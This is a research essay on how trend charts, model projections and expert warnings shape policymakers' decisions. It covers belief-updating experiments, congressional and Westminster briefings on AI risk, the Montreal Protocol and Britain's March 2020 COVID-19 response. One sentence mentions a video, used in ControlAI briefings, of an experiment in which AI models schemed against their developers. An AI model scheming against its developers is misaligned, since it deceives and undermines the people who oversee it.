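Other experiments have examined how officials revise their beliefs. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, surveyed 400 people, mostly at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops and offices. About a fifth were policymakers, such as government programme officers and mid-level ministry staff. The rest were researchers or staff of aid agencies and development banks.

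Participants estimated how much cash payments or school meals would raise school enrolment, and assigned probabilities to the possible effects. They then saw bar charts of hypothetical study results, which were randomly chosen to be better or worse than they had expected. Some charts also had confidence intervals, which show how precise a result is, and these were randomly narrow or wide. Afterwards, participants assigned probabilities again.

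Policymakers began with higher expectations than researchers and were more certain of them, although they knew less about the programmes. All the groups tended to revise their beliefs more after good news than bad. They also seemed to pay too little attention to the confidence intervals, though the evidence for this is weaker. Vivalt and Coville calculate that after six typical studies, somebody with these biases would think a programme about 9% more effective than the evidence justified, and would expect the true effect to lie within a range that was 31% too narrow.

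If this applies to AI, officials may respond less to a chart they take as a sign of danger than to the same chart presented as a sign of economic promise. They may also overlook how uncertain a forecast is. In a separate test in the same survey, people responded more to results when they saw more detail about the spread of estimates, which fits the COP21 finding about showing every model.

In *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*, Toma and Bell (2022) asked whether officials value a programme more when it does more good. According to the Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Understanding and improving how policymakers respond to program impact*, 192 US federal employees from 22 agencies took part in 2021. They read about hypothetical programmes that differed in how many people they reached, how long the effects lasted and whether they achieved the final goal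 or only an intermediate step. They then stated the highest cost at which they would support funding each programme.

Toma and Bell summarised the answers as an elasticity, roughly the percentage by which the stated value rises when impact rises by 1%. With an elasticity of 1, officials would value a programme twice as much if it had twice the impact. The elasticity was 0.33, so doubling the impact raised the value by only about 26% (2^0.33 ≈ 1.26). Some of this low sensitivity to impact may reflect genuine preferences, since an official can value launching a programme regardless of how many people it reaches.

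Simple changes in presentation made officials much more responsive to a programme's impact. When they saw two similar programmes side by side, the elasticity rose to 0.59, so doubling the impact raised the value they placed on a programme by about 50%. A calculator that converted the total cost into an annual cost per person raised the elasticity to 0.53, although it used only numbers officials already had. The low elasticity without these changes was therefore partly due to the difficulty of the task.

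Toma and Bell also asked federal employees what stopped them from using evidence. The most common answers were that they were unsure how to act on it and had difficulty interpreting what it implied. Officials shown a chart of AI time horizons still have to work out what it implies and how to act on it. A briefer could help by putting this year's value beside last year's and explaining what the difference means for a decision the official has to make.

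Officials may care less about the quality of evidence than researchers would like. When Nakajima (2021) asked US state and local education officials to choose between studies, the officials preferred larger studies and those from places like their own. They showed no preference for experiments over observational studies, although experiments are usually better at establishing cause and effect. Officials might similarly care more about whether an AI test resembles work in their own country than about how carefully the testers designed it.

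### Officials compared with the public

Only some of these experiments tested officials and other people in the same way, and their results differ on how the groups compare. The COP21 policymakers moved less towards the evidence than students did. The policymakers in Vivalt and Coville's study revised their beliefs by about as much as online workers did, with no significant difference in bias. Toma and Bell's federal employees were more responsive to impact than the public, whose elasticity was 0.21. A calculator or a side-by-side display helped both groups.

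Officials' existing views on the subject probably explain more of this than their profession does. Climate negotiators had worked on global warming for years and represented countries with established positions. The policymakers in Vivalt and Coville's survey knew relatively little about the programmes it covered, and their governments had no obvious stake in hypothetical results. In Zelizer's experiment, too, the effect of a briefing depended on the legislator's existing politics.

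Many officials are also interested in research. In Brazil, Hjort and colleagues found that mayors and other municipal officials would pay out of their own pockets to learn the results of policy evaluations.

On AI, many officials are probably still more like Vivalt and Coville's policymakers than like the climate negotiators. Schiff and Schiff found that legislators in states that had not yet passed AI laws were more likely to engage with the emails. Evidence may therefore influence officials more before their government commits to a position on AI than after they have to defend one.

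## What legislative staff and people who brief lawmakers report

Legislative aides often look at evidence first and decide whether the member needs to see it, whereas officials in experiments usually see it directly. Researchers have interviewed these aides, and a few campaigners have written about briefing lawmakers and their staff on AI.

### From the inbox to the member

In the US Congress, a chief of staff runs each member's office, a legislative director oversees policy, and legislative assistants each cover several subjects. Sheril Kirshenbaum, a fisheries biologist who became a Senate aide, writes in *“R&D” Means Something Different on Capitol Hill* (2025) that one or two assistants become the office's "science people", often without any scientific training. Her own subjects ranged from clean energy to toxic waste sites. The first person in an office to see a chart of AI time horizons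 is therefore probably a generalist with several other issues to handle that day.

Congressional aides have little time. One told researchers at American University that meetings rarely last longer than 30 minutes, and another said that staff often ignore emails that look automated. Kirshenbaum's *Left out of the Room Where it Happens* reports, based on interviews, that low pay also drives many aides out of Congress. An aide who has come to understand the subject may therefore leave before a bill comes up.

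British offices are smaller still. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025), García Martínez of ControlAI writes that members of the House of Commons typically have three to five staff, many of whom work mainly on constituents' problems, and that some members of the House of Lords have none. This may be partly why she gave 126 of her 140 introductory briefings to parliamentarians themselves, whereas American accounts mostly concern aides.

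*Exploring the Self-Perceived Role of Senior Legislative Staffers in Decision-Making* (Kirshenbaum, 2024) describes a model that Paul Sabatier and David Whiteman published in 1985, in which outside sources inform staff, staff inform the legislators who specialise in a subject, and those specialists inform other legislators. A member who votes on an AI bill may therefore know only what a colleague said about it shortly before the vote.

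A warning such as "the people building it say it could kill us" is easier to pass on in conversation than a graph. García Martínez tries to give parliamentarians lines they can repeat, such as "AI is grown, not built", because they will have to explain their position to constituents and colleagues in their own words. Someone who brings a trend chart could also supply a sentence to repeat, such as "the length of task it can do doubles every seven months".

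### Deciding with evidence and defending with it

Evidence that reaches the right person may still not affect the office's decision. *Science communication in Congress* (Akerlof, Lemos and colleagues, 2023) draws on 2017–2019 interviews with 58 congressional aides who covered energy, natural resources and science, and on a survey of 68 scientists and engineers who had spent a year in Congress as fellows. It distinguishes between using science to form or revise a position ("substantive use") and using it to support a position the office already held ("strategic use").

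Aides used science strategically 73% of the time and substantively 19% of the time, according to Faunalytics' *Congress Treats Science As A Rhetorical Tool*, a summary for animal advocates. For the fellows, who are trained scientists, the figures were 68% and 18%. Azma (2024), in *Comparing Scientists' and Non-Scientists' Use of Science in Congress*, reports that Akerlof gave rounder figures for aides in a talk, 70% and 30%. Because the fellows and aides used science so similarly, the pattern probably has more to do with how Congress works than with a lack of expertise. It may be weaker on other subjects, since energy and the environment are unusually partisan.

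These figures are a reason not to measure a chart's influence by how often politicians cite it. A senator who displays METR's chart in a speech may have decided to regulate AI long before seeing it.

Undecided offices have the most to learn from evidence but find it hardest to use. Among aides who used science to form a position, 94% said they lacked time, compared with 67% of those who used it to defend one. Those forming a position also had more trouble finding information and knowing whom to ask. Akerlof, Lemos and colleagues, in *Science communication poses barriers in Congress for evidence-based policymaking*, had expected this because advocacy groups are less likely to supply information on issues that are not yet polarised. A campaigner removes some of these obstacles by explaining a chart in person, but not by emailing a report.

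A study of state legislators suggests that research has more influence on new or technical issues where they have not taken a position, and that it matters most early on, while a committee is still working on the bill. Karen and Bret Bogenschneider describe the study in an article for SPSP, an association of social psychologists. The study included 123 legislators in Indiana and Wisconsin, another 32 whom those legislators nominated as exemplary users of research, and 13 other political figures, such as governors and heads of lobbying firms.

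Few members of Congress had probably committed themselves on AI in 2023, when one campaigner found that most aides had no strong views on its risks. That may be changing. García Martínez notes that technology companies and investors were raising up to $200 million to influence the 2026 US midterm elections. As more politicians take positions on AI, they will have more use for charts and warnings that support the positions they already hold.

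### Whom staff believe

For her dissertation, Kirshenbaum interviewed 26 current and former senior aides in 2022, 15 from Democratic offices and 11 from Republican ones. She asked where they would look for information on climate change, genetically modified organisms and PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals. She ranked the sources by how often and how favourably the aides mentioned them.

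Party leadership came first, followed by committee staff, the internet, constituents, colleagues and government bodies such as the Congressional Research Service. Industry lobbyists came seventh, ahead of academic scientists, think tanks and, last, non-governmental organisations. Aides valued lobbyists for their long experience of an issue and for saying frankly what deal their clients would accept.

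This ranking is discouraging for both trend charts and expert warnings about AI. METR and the Center for AI Safety are both non-profits, and many of the people who signed the Center's extinction statement are academics. Some of Kirshenbaum's interviewees suspected that non-profits exaggerate to raise money.

The aides complained about both data and warnings. One Republican called academics "obsessed with statistical modeling" and said they miss much of what is going on. A Democrat said that "data on a piece of paper doesn't always help you understand the implications". Another Democrat described spending whole days with visitors who announce a crisis, and estimated that they are not telling the truth 95% of the time. Anyone who warns of human extinction has to overcome that distrust.

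The exact order of the ranking deserves little weight. Kirshenbaum found many of the aides through her own contacts, and she conducted and analysed the interviews herself. She interviewed only 26 people, so a few different interviewees could have moved scientists above lobbyists.

A project at American University gives a more favourable picture of how Congress sees scientists. *Recommended Practices for Science Communication with Policymakers*, by Suhay, Cloyd and colleagues, drew on interviews with 22 members of Congress and 20 staff. Great Basin Fire Science Exchange's *Some advice for getting a politician to listen to science* describes them as an even mix of liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans. Most interviewees held universities, scientific societies and government laboratories in high regard.

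The two studies are partly compatible, because an aide can respect scientists and still phone a lobbyist whose number they already have. Kirshenbaum's interviewees said the scientists who influenced them most were those they had come to know personally. But some said Republican offices distrust anything from a university, which is harder to reconcile with the American University findings. Politicians who agree to talk to university researchers may think better of universities than those who refuse.

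Suhay and colleagues offer the only advice about charts in these four studies. They write that people understand and remember numbers better from graphics than from tables, but they don't compare graphics with a plain sentence. Their guide draws on hundreds of academic publications as well as interviews with politicians, so this advice may not come from the interviews. For a first meeting, they recommend a single page of key points, with a longer report available because staff look for signs that they can trust the claims.

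They also recommend stories about one person or community, followed by figures showing that the case is typical. Without those figures, a story can crowd out research. Once a bill is "named after somebody", one Republican state legislator said, "you know research is screwed". A story about a child harmed by a chatbot could move a legislature faster than any chart, but the resulting law might address that harm and not more capable systems.

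State legislators judged research less by its methods than by its source's reputation for being reliable and nonpartisan. Because they had to negotiate with opponents, they also needed evidence those opponents would accept. If members of Congress think the same way, METR's choice of test tasks will matter less to them than whether both parties regard METR as neutral. For an expert warning, the equivalent of a neutral source is a list of signatories that includes people each side already trusts.

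### Meetings about AI in Washington

In *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, a dialogue with hath, Akash Wasil describes 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff in May and June 2023. He was working with the Center for AI Safety and had helped draft its extinction statement. Most of the people he met were legislative assistants or the more junior legislative correspondents.

Many of them told Wasil that they could see how AI might threaten global security, though he had expected them to dismiss extinction as science fiction. They were grateful for the chance to ask basic questions. But he also found that people who seemed worried often had no plans to act and were glad that somebody else was thinking about it. Only about a tenth of offices were considering introducing AI legislation or playing a central part in somebody else's.

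Many aides asked whether he had a draft bill, which he did not. He had been working on a response to a government consultation that ran to more than 20 pages. Halfway through his meetings, he started bringing a one-page summary. In hindsight, he would have brought a summary and a draft bill from the start.

Wasil points out that aides are supposed to be kind to visitors and will not tell them they have wasted everybody's time. He therefore judged aides' interest by their actions, such as sending him drafts or introducing him to colleagues. Two members of Congress met him through such introductions. From many friendly conversations, he counted only about four aides who cared a great deal about extinction risk and were in a position to help advance legislation. He thinks finding them was probably most of what the trip achieved.

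The extinction statement came out during this period, and Wasil began mentioning it in his introductions. He does not compare the meetings before and after its release, though doing so would have given weak evidence of what the signatures added.

### Meetings about AI in Westminster

García Martínez built her briefings around the same statement. If she tells a parliamentarian that AI could cause human extinction, they naturally ask "How so?", and she has to prove it as a stranger from a campaign group. So she begins by quoting the statement and handing over the list of names. Some parliamentarians read down the list and remark on the names they recognise, such as Bill Gates. She waits until then to explain why these people are worried.

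This approach makes sense given Kirshenbaum's ranking, because it replaces non-governmental organisations, which staff tend to doubt, with sources they may respect. When someone objects that company heads are hyping AI, García Martínez points to the scientists on the list and to company employees who risked millions of dollars in shares to issue similar warnings.

After just over 70 briefings, one in three of the lawmakers briefed had publicly backed ControlAI's campaign. Aides and MPs had predicted that nobody would sign a text containing the word "extinction". A public signature is much better evidence than a compliment because signing can embarrass the lawmaker.

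It is less clear what the signatories were persuaded of. The text also says that specialised AI boosts growth and public services, and that the government should keep its promise to regulate the most powerful systems. A parliamentarian could sign mainly because of that promise. They could also accept the opening sentence without agreeing with the experts, since it only reports what the experts said.

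The experts' names were probably only part of the explanation, because the list of famous signatories was available from the beginning and the campaign's success rate seems to have risen later. An assessment co-written by lgonza, a member of a group that collaborates with ControlAI, estimates that by May 2026 the campaign had succeeded with about 48.5% of the politicians who met ControlAI and did not already support it. If that figure is comparable with the earlier one in three, roughly 60% of the later meetings must have succeeded.

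García Martínez writes that the first ten supporters were the hardest to win. After 40 or 50 had signed, they began introducing colleagues, and MPs found it easier to join people they trusted. Her pitch had also improved with practice, and more constituents were writing to their MPs. It's impossible to tell how much each of these helped, but an official may care more about which colleagues have signed than about which scientists have.

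lgonza also compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. Zero Hour, which promotes a climate bill, won the support of 246 parliamentarians in about five and a half years, or roughly 45 a year. ControlAI won 125 in 16 months, which is about twice that rate. The comparison shows that the campaign was unusually fast, but the causes, methods and commitments differed too much to credit the expert warning. No group of parliamentarians got the same briefing without the list of names.

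Some supporters have done more than sign. In March 2026, a cross-party group of MPs proposed an amendment that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Alex Sobel, an MP who supports the campaign, drafted it with ControlAI's help. The House of Commons had not considered the amendment by the time of lgonza's assessment, so it shows that some supporters were willing to spend effort on the issue, but not that they could change the law.

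### What the briefers brought with them

None of these accounts describes how lawmakers reacted to a trend chart. Besides the list of signatories, García Martínez uses opinion polls, newspaper articles and a short video about an experiment in which AI models schemed against their developers. Parliamentarians often ask to keep the articles. She presents the articles and polls as signs that the public cares, which matters to lawmakers because they need votes.

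The absence of a chart is a little surprising, because one of García Martínez's main difficulties is that lawmakers underestimate AI, and a time-horizon chart addresses that directly. An aide told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones". But she jokes that a robot doing a backflip gives people a better gut sense of what is coming than any polished pitch. Lawmakers who asked ChatGPT for a speech in their own style were often surprised by the result, and unlike a chart, such a demonstration doesn't require them to trust whoever made it.

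Alon Torres, who prepared handouts for meetings with congressional offices, comes closer to using trend evidence. *Congressional Briefing Printouts* describes a four-page document that begins with who is sounding the alarm and then covers how fast AI capabilities are growing. In *Meeting Cheat Sheet*, the figures he suggests mentioning aloud include poll results, a company head's estimate of the chance of catastrophe and the number of people who signed two warnings, but no capability trends. He does not report how offices responded.

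Torres's sheet recommends García Martínez's advice, so this isn't independent confirmation that warnings work better. Campaigners learn from one another, and a method can spread because of an early success and a good write-up. They may have tried charts and found them useless, or never tried them.

Some lawmakers would probably welcome a steep line on a chart, while others would be alarmed. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, a press report on Rep. Dave Min's website, describes a meeting with a panellist whose company had used AI to automate and speed up manufacturing. Representative Eric Burlison compared it to *Star Trek* and later asked what congressional districts should do to attract AI firms. Representative Maxwell Frost feared that Congress would fail to set sensible limits and that in ten years "the house is on fire".

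## The Antarctic ozone hole and the Montreal Protocol

Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet radiation that can cause skin cancer. In September 1987, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals then common in refrigerators and, outside the United States, in spray cans. Every country has since joined. Popular accounts often credit the treaty to the discovery of the ozone hole, a region over Antarctica where much of the ozone disappears each spring. History.com's *Discovery of Antarctic ozone hole announced* describes the treaty as a "direct response" to the 1985 paper that reported the hole. The dates of events and officials' papers from the time are the best test of that claim.

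### A graph and a map

Only one of the two pictures that made the ozone hole famous is a trend chart. It appeared in *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction* (Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin, 1985), published in *Nature* that May. All three researchers worked for the British Antarctic Survey, whose staff had measured ozone from the ground at Halley Bay since 1957. The chart shows average ozone for each October, during the Antarctic spring. The points drop steeply from the late 1970s, and by 1984 springtime ozone was about 40% lower than in the 1960s. A second panel shows no such fall in February.

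*A visual history of the ozone hole* (Grevsmühl, 2017) draws on interviews and drafts to show that the team designed the graph to persuade. Farman wanted even lay readers to see the point at once. An early draft by Shanklin had a longer year axis, which made the decline look gentler. The published version also plots CFC levels on an inverted scale, so that rising CFCs and falling ozone follow the same path. This suggested that CFCs were the cause but did not prove it. Few news outlets noticed the paper, and even fewer noticed the graphs. Grevsmühl thinks this was partly because the graphs showed conditions at a single place.

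The other picture is a map of the southern hemisphere. NASA scientists made each map from about 140,000 satellite readings taken in one day, adding contour lines and using artificial colours for different ozone levels. A map shows how large the hole was that day, but not how it had developed. Bhartia and McPeters (2018) recall in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* that NASA scientists first presented one at a conference in Prague in August 1985. Later that month the chemist Sherwood Rowland borrowed a copy at another meeting and gave it to the *New York Times*. The newspaper printed a map on 7 November with an article that introduced the word "hole" to the public.

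Bhartia and McPeters, who worked on the data, say that NASA's software flagged the low ozone readings and that staff noticed within hours. Their account contradicts the well-known story that NASA's computers automatically threw the readings away as errors. The scientists then waited for confirmation because a ground station at the South Pole had mistakenly reported normal ozone. Satellites had recorded occasional low readings as early as 1970, so the surprise was the long decline in the British record. The trend chart therefore did more than the map to convince scientists, although the map reached the public.

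It is harder to say when officials first saw either picture. In an interview quoted by a reader of RealClimate, a climate science blog, Farman recalled, without giving a date, that the US embassy had phoned to invite him to look at the satellite maps, so American diplomats evidently knew about them.

### What came before the pictures

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1974 | Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warn that CFCs could destroy ozone |
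| 1977–78 | Congress passes an ozone protection law, and the US bans CFCs in non-essential aerosols |
| March 1985 | Governments adopt the Vienna Convention, which provides for research but no controls |
| May 1985 | *Nature* publishes the Halley Bay graph |
| November 1985 | The *New York Times* prints a satellite map |
| December 1986 | Formal talks on a treaty to control CFCs begin |
| September 1987 | Governments sign the Montreal Protocol |
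| March 1988 | The Ozone Trends Panel reports that CFCs are destroying ozone |
| June 1990 | Governments meeting in London agree to phase out CFCs entirely |

The 1974 paper was an expert warning based on theory. Molina and Rowland had worked out that CFCs survive long enough to drift into the upper atmosphere, where radiation breaks them down and releases chlorine. Other researchers had recently shown that chlorine could destroy ozone. Nobody had measured any ozone loss, but within four years the United States had passed a law and banned some uses of CFCs. The ban was a relatively easy decision because it covered only non-essential aerosols, not refrigeration, foam or electronics.

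A trend chart could not have prompted that ban. Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator, told a Senate committee that chlorine over Antarctica had tripled before it visibly affected ozone (*The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, 2005). A graph of the Halley Bay readings drawn in 1974 would probably have been reassuring.

The pictures also cannot explain why governments were negotiating in 1987. A State Department memo included with Benedick's *Domestic Policy Council Meeting on Protocol to Control Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* (1987) records that the Vienna conference had already called for more workshops and then a treaty to control CFCs, in 1987 if possible. The conference took place two months before the Halley Bay paper was published. The hole could still have affected whether governments kept to this timetable and how much they agreed to cut CFCs.

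### Whether the hole influenced the talks

Benedick testified that, during the negotiations, the arguments for controls rested on unproven theories. Thirty years of measurements had not shown a statistically meaningful loss of ozone over the middle latitudes, where most of the negotiating countries lay. The few ground-level measurements of ultraviolet radiation showed a decrease. Most scientists found the Antarctic hole alarming but treated it as an anomaly, because their models had not predicted it and it might have had natural causes. Farman's team blamed chlorine, but RealClimate notes that rising ozone-poor air and the solar cycle were still credible explanations in 1985.

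Documents from 1987 support him. In June, the Domestic Policy Council, a cabinet-level committee, sent President Reagan a memo setting out the options for the US position. It cites models in which significant ozone loss was likely by 2040, although nearly half the springtime ozone over Halley Bay was already gone. Neither Antarctica nor the hole appears in the memo's published text or in a letter that George Shultz, the secretary of state, wrote that month to defend the treaty against opponents in the cabinet.

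This is good evidence that the hole was not part of the official case, but weaker evidence that it had no influence. Benedick had told his delegation never to exaggerate the science, to avoid giving opponents an easy target. Negotiators privately worried about the hole would therefore have had good reason not to mention it. He was also looking back on his own success, and he presents the treaty as a triumph of acting before the evidence was complete. A treaty that was simply a reaction to a frightening discovery would fit that story less well.

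Others argue that the hole changed the political mood. Grevsmühl credits NASA's maps with helping to put ozone on the public and international political agendas. Goodman and Bogart, in *The Negotiations Leading to the 1987 Montreal Protocol*, a teaching case for diplomats, argue that the discovery led the Reagan administration to step up its discussions with industry and other countries. A New Zealand newspaper article from the time, *Protocol expected to help save ozone*, also reported that scientists' growing concern had hastened the treaty, particularly since the discovery of the hole two years earlier.

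These accounts mostly concern the discovery as a whole, not the pictures. Small dating errors can also make a picture look more influential than it was. Grevsmühl places a cover of the German magazine *Der Spiegel* about the hole in August 1987, just before the treaty. Schröder, in *How is the hole in the ozone layer?*, dates such a cover to late November. If Schröder is right, the cover appeared too late to influence the German delegation in Montreal.

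Bhartia and McPeters write that the Antarctic ozone hole arguably did not directly influence the signing of the Montreal Protocol. They think it mattered greatly afterwards, by helping the public and policymakers accept the phase-out of CFCs.

### Cancer deaths, substitutes and the threat of regulation

Reagan's cabinet was divided, mainly over how far to cut CFC production. Nearly everyone accepted a freeze, and most accepted a later cut of 20%. Only the State Department and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted a further 30% cut to take effect automatically unless two-thirds of the treaty's members voted to stop it. Interior Secretary Donald Hodel led the opposition.

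Estimates of skin cancer deaths helped the treaty's supporters. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024), a collection of declassified documents, includes a May 1987 cost-benefit analysis by the president's Council of Economic Advisers. The economists estimated that a freeze and a 20% cut would prevent about 992,900 American deaths, and that the benefits would be roughly 100 times the costs. The disputed 30% cut would prevent another 78,700 deaths, only about 7% of the total, but they thought it was also worth the cost.

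In *Stratospheric Ozone* (1987), talking points for a meeting with Reagan, economists at the Council of Economic Advisers compared environmentalists to the boy who cried wolf and admitted that they themselves had begun as sceptics. The reliability of their figures depended on models that estimated cancer deaths as far ahead as 2165. But the figures gave the president a number of deaths for each of his options, which neither the graph nor the map could provide.

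After the meeting on 18 June, Reagan wrote in his diary, "Right now I don't have the answers." Within a week he had approved the automatic 30% cut and the State Department's other positions. The National Security Archive calls the reason "something of a mystery" but thinks the cost-benefit analysis must have played a major part. Benedick credited Shultz's behind-the-scenes work, and thought it also mattered that opponents had been ridiculed for suggesting that people could protect themselves with cowboy hats and sunglasses. *Richard Benedick, Negotiator of Landmark Ozone Treaty, Dies at 88* (2024), an obituary reposted by Talk With Rattan, mentions as a possible personal reason that Reagan had recently had a cancerous growth removed.

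Industry had also become less hostile. In September 1986 an alliance of about 500 American companies that made or used CFCs dropped its total opposition to controls. At first it accepted only a limit on future growth, far less than the treaty eventually required, but by June 1987 it supported at least a worldwide freeze. Shultz wrote that companies could manage the 20% cut with existing alternatives. The next 30% would require new products, and companies would have 8 to 12 years to develop them.

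American companies had another reason to prefer a treaty. The law Congress passed in 1977 required the EPA to propose controls on any substance it could reasonably expect to damage the ozone layer and endanger health. Environmentalists had sued, and a court had set the agency a deadline for deciding whether more rules were necessary. If the talks failed, American firms might face strict limits while their foreign competitors did not. Molina and Rowland's warning therefore still had some influence in 1987, through the 1977 law.

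The hole may have contributed to some of these pressures. The satellite map had been public for ten months when the companies changed their position, which Benedick attributes to growing scientific agreement. In early June 1987 the Senate voted 80–2 for a treaty that would cut CFCs by at least half, and news about Antarctica may have won some of those votes. But neither the legal threat nor the economists' estimates depended on the hole.

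American pressure also influenced other governments. The European Community was the main opponent of controls when the talks began, and Benedick recalls finding an official European instruction drafted on a French chemical company's letterhead. But by June 1987 the Community had proposed a 20% cut and agreed to consider a further 30%. West Germany and Japan told American officials that earlier US approaches had made them rethink their positions. They asked whether the United States was now backing down, which gave Shultz a strong argument against doing so.

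### What changed once scientists knew the cause

While negotiators were finishing the treaty in Montreal, scientists were flying research aircraft through the hole to measure its chemistry. About two weeks after the signing, they announced high levels of chlorine and the largest Antarctic ozone loss yet recorded. In *Cable State 382907*, the State Department immediately told embassies to make sure host governments knew about the preliminary findings, which it said confirmed the wisdom of the treaty. The cable is the clearest record of officials using the hole to persuade other officials, and it concerned the new measurements rather than the pictures from 1985.

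In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists, published its review of the evidence. The panel concluded that CFCs and related chemicals were responsible for the hole. It also found that ozone had fallen over heavily populated parts of the northern hemisphere, by 1.7–3% according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*. These losses were much smaller than those over Antarctica, but they affected the countries that made and used most CFCs. The findings also showed that the models behind the treaty had been too optimistic. Chlorine levels would have to fall, not just stabilise, for the hole to close.

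Policy then moved quickly. The chemical company DuPont had refused three senators' request to stop making CFCs, but it reversed its position about three weeks later, after the panel reported. In September 1988 the head of the EPA called for a complete phase-out, which the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) described as a major change in policy. The treaty already required regular scientific reviews, so governments could tighten it without starting again. In London in 1990, they agreed to eliminate CFCs.

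The graph and the first map had been public since 1985, yet in 1987 governments agreed only to halve CFC use. The main new evidence governments had by 1990 was proof of the cause and measured ozone losses over their own countries. This evidence explains the full phase-out better than the pictures do. Another change was that companies had begun racing to develop substitutes once the treaty guaranteed a market for them. The pictures more plausibly affected how quickly governments reached the first agreement and how readily the public and legislators accepted it. There is little sign that they determined the size of the 1987 cuts, which officials justified with model forecasts, estimates of cancer deaths and judgements about what industry could manage.

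## Epidemic curves and models in March 2020

Governments took more than two years to agree on a treaty after the first graph of the ozone hole. In March 2020 the British government dropped its original plan for COVID-19 within days, and its advisers used graphs throughout. A public inquiry has since published thousands of messages, notes and minutes, which make it unusually easy to check what Prime Minister Boris Johnson saw and when.

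### A sketch, a count and a projection

The "flatten the curve" diagram illustrates an idea and is not plotted from data. A tall, narrow hump represents an epidemic that nobody slows, and a low, wide one represents an epidemic that people delay by keeping apart. Only the tall hump rises above a dashed horizontal line, which marks how many patients hospitals can treat at once. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention published the two humps in its 2007 guidance on flu pandemics. Drew Harris, a public health analyst in Philadelphia, circulated a version with the hospital line in late February 2020, and it soon spread around the world.

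British officials were already describing the same idea in words. In a briefing of 28 February, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), the civil servant Katharine Hammond explained that it might be possible to delay the epidemic and lower its peak, moving it past the winter rush in the National Health Service (NHS). She also warned that other patients might die if the NHS became overloaded, but said nobody had modelled this yet.

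In March 2020, limited testing made trend charts of cases and deaths less reliable. On 12 March the UK had confirmed 590 cases, but Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, thought that 5,000 to 10,000 people were infected. Deaths are harder to miss, but they reflect infections from several weeks earlier.

A model projection shows what would follow from a set of assumptions, but it can look like the continuation of a trend chart. In *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, the Inquiry's report on political decisions, Hallett (2025) distinguishes forecasts, which estimate what will happen, from scenarios, which explore what would happen if a government did or did not act. She found that ministers failed to understand the difference.

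### Report 9

Neil Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial College London published the most famous projection on 16 March in *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*, usually called Report 9. They adapted their flu simulation, in which individual people live in households, go to school or work, and meet others in the community. In their main scenario, they assumed that each infected person infected 2.4 others at the start, cases initially doubled every five days, and 0.9% of infected people died. They also assumed that about 4.4% of infected people needed hospital treatment, and that 30% of those needed intensive care.

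A simulation projected that 81% of people would catch the virus if nobody did anything. *Impact of Non-pharmaceutical Interventions to Reduce COVID19 Mortality and Healthcare Demand* (2020), a Links Medicus digest for doctors, gives the projected deaths as about 510,000 in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States. A reader could get close to the British figure without a simulation. If 81% of Great Britain's roughly 65 million people caught the virus, nearly 53 million would be infected, and if 0.9% of them died, there would be about 475,000 deaths.

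Ferguson's team calculated these totals by assuming that people would carry on as normal while so many others were dying. The team thought this unlikely, so the totals were not forecasts, and the real toll would probably have been lower even without a lockdown. But the totals also left out the extra deaths that overwhelmed hospitals would cause.

The simulation was more useful for comparing policies. Ferguson's team plotted the number of intensive care beds that patients would need each month, with a horizontal red line for the number hospitals could provide in an emergency. With no measures, demand peaked at more than 30 times that capacity. The best version of the government's existing approach was to isolate the sick, quarantine their households and keep older people away from others. Report 9 estimated that this would roughly halve deaths, but that demand would still peak at eight times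 capacity.

The popular drawing suggested that the low hump would fit under the line, but it had no scale, so whoever drew it had assumed that the hump would fit.

Only measures strong enough to shrink the epidemic kept demand for intensive care beds near the capacity line. One scenario in Report 9 combined isolation and household quarantine with school closures and distancing for everyone, starting once intensive care units were diagnosing 300 new cases a week. In the model, this cut deaths over two years from 510,000 to 34,000 and peak demand from 180,000 beds to 4,000, but distancing had to be in force about three-quarters of the time.

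### Britain from 12 to 23 March

On 12 March, Johnson asked people with symptoms to stay at home for a week, and Vallance said that the UK was about four weeks behind Italy. The Inquiry later concluded that efforts to contain the virus had already failed by then, but that scientists did not advise a change because they did not know how far it had spread (Pym, *England chief medical officer 'wrong' for not abandoning containment*).

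On 13 March the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which advised ministers, learned that its data were five to seven days out of date. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*, it became clear that day that there were several times more cases than anybody had estimated, and that the virus might overwhelm hospitals even if its spread was slowed. During the meeting David Halpern, who led a team of behavioural scientists, wrote "We are not ready" on a piece of paper. Ben Warner, a data scientist in Johnson's office, reworded it more crudely. Halpern called the meeting the moment when the "penny dropped", according to the Jersey Evening Post's *No 10 adviser penned graphic note on UK's readiness for Covid* (2023).

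The next day, Johnson's chief adviser, Dominic Cummings, stood at a whiteboard in the prime minister's office with Warner beside him. BBC News' *The private notes and secret documents that tell the inside story* describes photographs of the boards, which show hand-drawn charts. Written on one graph is a prediction that more than 100,000 people would be "dying in corridors" if the virus spread unchecked, and on another is a note that a lockdown would slow the virus and buy time. Cummings says that Johnson was in the room, along with political advisers, civil servants and the head of an AI company. On 15 March, Cummings messaged Johnson that Vallance supported a "Plan B" of doing whatever it took to stop the NHS from collapsing.

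On Monday 16 March, the day Imperial published Report 9, Johnson asked everybody to avoid non-essential contact and work from home if they could. Neither was compulsory. In his *Prime Minister's statement on coronavirus (COVID-19)* the following day, he said his first aim was to stop the disease from overwhelming the NHS.

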